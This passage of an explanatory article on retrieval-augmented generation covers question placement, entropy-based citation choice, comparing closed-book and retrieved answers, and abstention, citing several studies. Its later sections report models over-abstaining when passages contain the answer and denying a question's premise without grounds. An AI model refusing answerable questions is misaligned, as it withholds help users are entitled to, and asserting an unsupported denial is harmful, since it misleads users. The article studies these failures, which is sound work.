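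A simpler method from the same study puts the question before the passages and requires no training. Language models process text from left to right, so when the question comes last, they process the passages without having seen the question. Putting the question first raised GPT-4o's score on Natural Questions from 56.3% to 61.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 46.7% to 52.4%. GPT-4o improved on all five collections, although two smaller models lost up to about a point on some.

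### Choosing citations by entropy

Gao and colleagues (2026) found that medical models favor external citations when these conflict with the models' own view. They also found that useful citations go with lower token entropy, so their system uses entropy to choose among citations. Token entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

Suppose the question is again which drug reverses heparin. With one citation in the prompt, the model assigns protamine a probability of 90% and two other drugs 5% each, so the entropy is 0.39. With a different citation, it assigns the three drugs 40%, 35% and 25%, and the entropy is 1.08. The system would choose the first citation, which supports the correct answer. If the model was wrong at first and a passage clearly states the right answer, choosing the lowest entropy also favors the correction.

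But the entropy doesn't depend on which drug the model favors. If a misleading passage about warfarin makes the model 90% sure of vitamin K, the entropy is again 0.39, and the system would be just as likely to choose that passage. The system could also favor an outdated paper with a firm conclusion over a careful review that reports mixed evidence, because the paper makes the model confident while the review may leave it undecided.

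Irrelevant text alone can lower entropy. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on four-option questions from MedMCQA. In one test, they added three passages taken from unrelated questions. When Phi-3.5, a small model, answered wrongly, it gave its chosen option an average probability of 51% without passages and 80% with the three irrelevant passages before the question, while entropy fell from 1.09 to 0.49. The two groups of wrong answers contain different questions, but a jump this large is a reason to distrust the model's confidence.

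Most of the other models did not become more confident when given irrelevant passages, which Ozaki and colleagues take as a sign that these models can identify unrelated documents. Llama-3.1-8B hardly reacted to any passage, even one that explained the correct answer. An entropy rule that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

### Answering first and comparing

A model can also answer closed-book, without the passages, then answer again with them and compare the two answers. If they agree, the system returns that answer. If they differ, it has to choose one. Answering first doesn't protect the model by itself. In the example about Henry VIII's second wife, the model first answered correctly, then changed its answer after reading the passages.

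How good does the choice have to be? Consider only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right. If the system picks the right one with probability s, it beats both always using the passages and never using them only when:

s > larger of the two flip counts / (helpful flips + harmful flips)

The flips that Dong and colleagues and She and colleagues counted give these thresholds:

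| Model and questions | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Right choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, supplied passages | 33.7% | 3.7% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 14.7% | 13.2% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MedQA | 23 | 17 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MedXpertQA | 66 | 13 | 84% |

When the passages are usually right, the comparison has to be very accurate to be worth making.

A model can choose between its own answer and the passage using the same confidence check as in adaptive retrieval, which protects right answers that the model is sure of. But if the model is confidently wrong and the passage is right, the check rejects the correction. This is likely after a guideline changes, because most of the model's training data may still repeat the old advice. The check would also help little on questions like those in MedXpertQA, where She and colleagues found confidence uninformative.

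A model can also be trained to compare the evidence for each answer option. *MedJudgeRAG* turns the retrieved documents into a network of linked facts. The model assesses what these facts imply for each option, then decides from those assessments how to use the retrieved knowledge. It learns this procedure from worked examples written by another model. This could help when a passage supports one option only weakly, but a clear false statement could still lead the model to the wrong answer.

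*MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach, requiring the model to ground everything it writes in the retrieved documents. This rule rightly favors a correct passage when the model is wrong, but it also stops the model from giving a correct answer from memory when no passage supports it.

### Learning when to abstain

Abstention makes sense when neither the passages nor the model's memory contains the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding new items. The library contained wiki pages as of March 31, 2025. The researchers wrote 300 questions from pages created after that date and 700 that could be answered from the library.

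One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that the item did not exist and would provide 0 points. The researchers call this premise denial and count it as a failure because the model had no grounds for the claim. A medical model could make the same mistake about a newly approved drug.

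Models correctly abstained from answering more often with five passages from a single search than with no retrieval, and the difference was statistically significant in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Letting the models request up to two more searches made correct abstention significantly less common in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Adding query rewriting and reranking also made correct abstention less common in all 12 models tested. This fits Amiraz and colleagues' finding that irrelevant passages are more distracting after reranking.

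Newer and larger models were not reliably better at abstaining. Without retrieval, step-by-step reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly worse at abstaining, mostly because they denied the question's premise instead of admitting uncertainty. Counting premise denials as abstentions changes that result, but the retrieval results still hold. Training a model to abstain can help more than making it larger. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model matched or beat much larger models that lacked this training.

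Instructing a model to abstain when the passages lack an answer does little against a misleading passage, because that passage does contain an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports this failure in small models. A system could instead abstain whenever the model's answers with and without the passages disagree. This would keep the user from seeing a wrong answer when a passage misleads the model, but it would also withhold the correct answer when a passage fixes the model's mistake.

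Models can also abstain when the passages plainly contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) calls this over-abstention and reports large differences between models. The prompt can make it worse. When Kachuee and colleagues changed one step of a prompt for Llama-3.3-70B to emphasize saying "I don't know", incomplete answers and refusals rose from 12.1% to 21.4%. False answers fell from 18.7% to 15.5%, but accurate answers fell by almost twice as much, from 69.2% to 63.2%.

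Whether that is a good exchange depends on the cost of an error. If a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, the model should answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies:

p > c / (1 + c)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold for answering is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. By the same reasoning, the emphasis on "I don't know" is worthwhile when an error does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A wrong drug dose could easily exceed that ratio, while a wrong answer in a trivia game probably would not.
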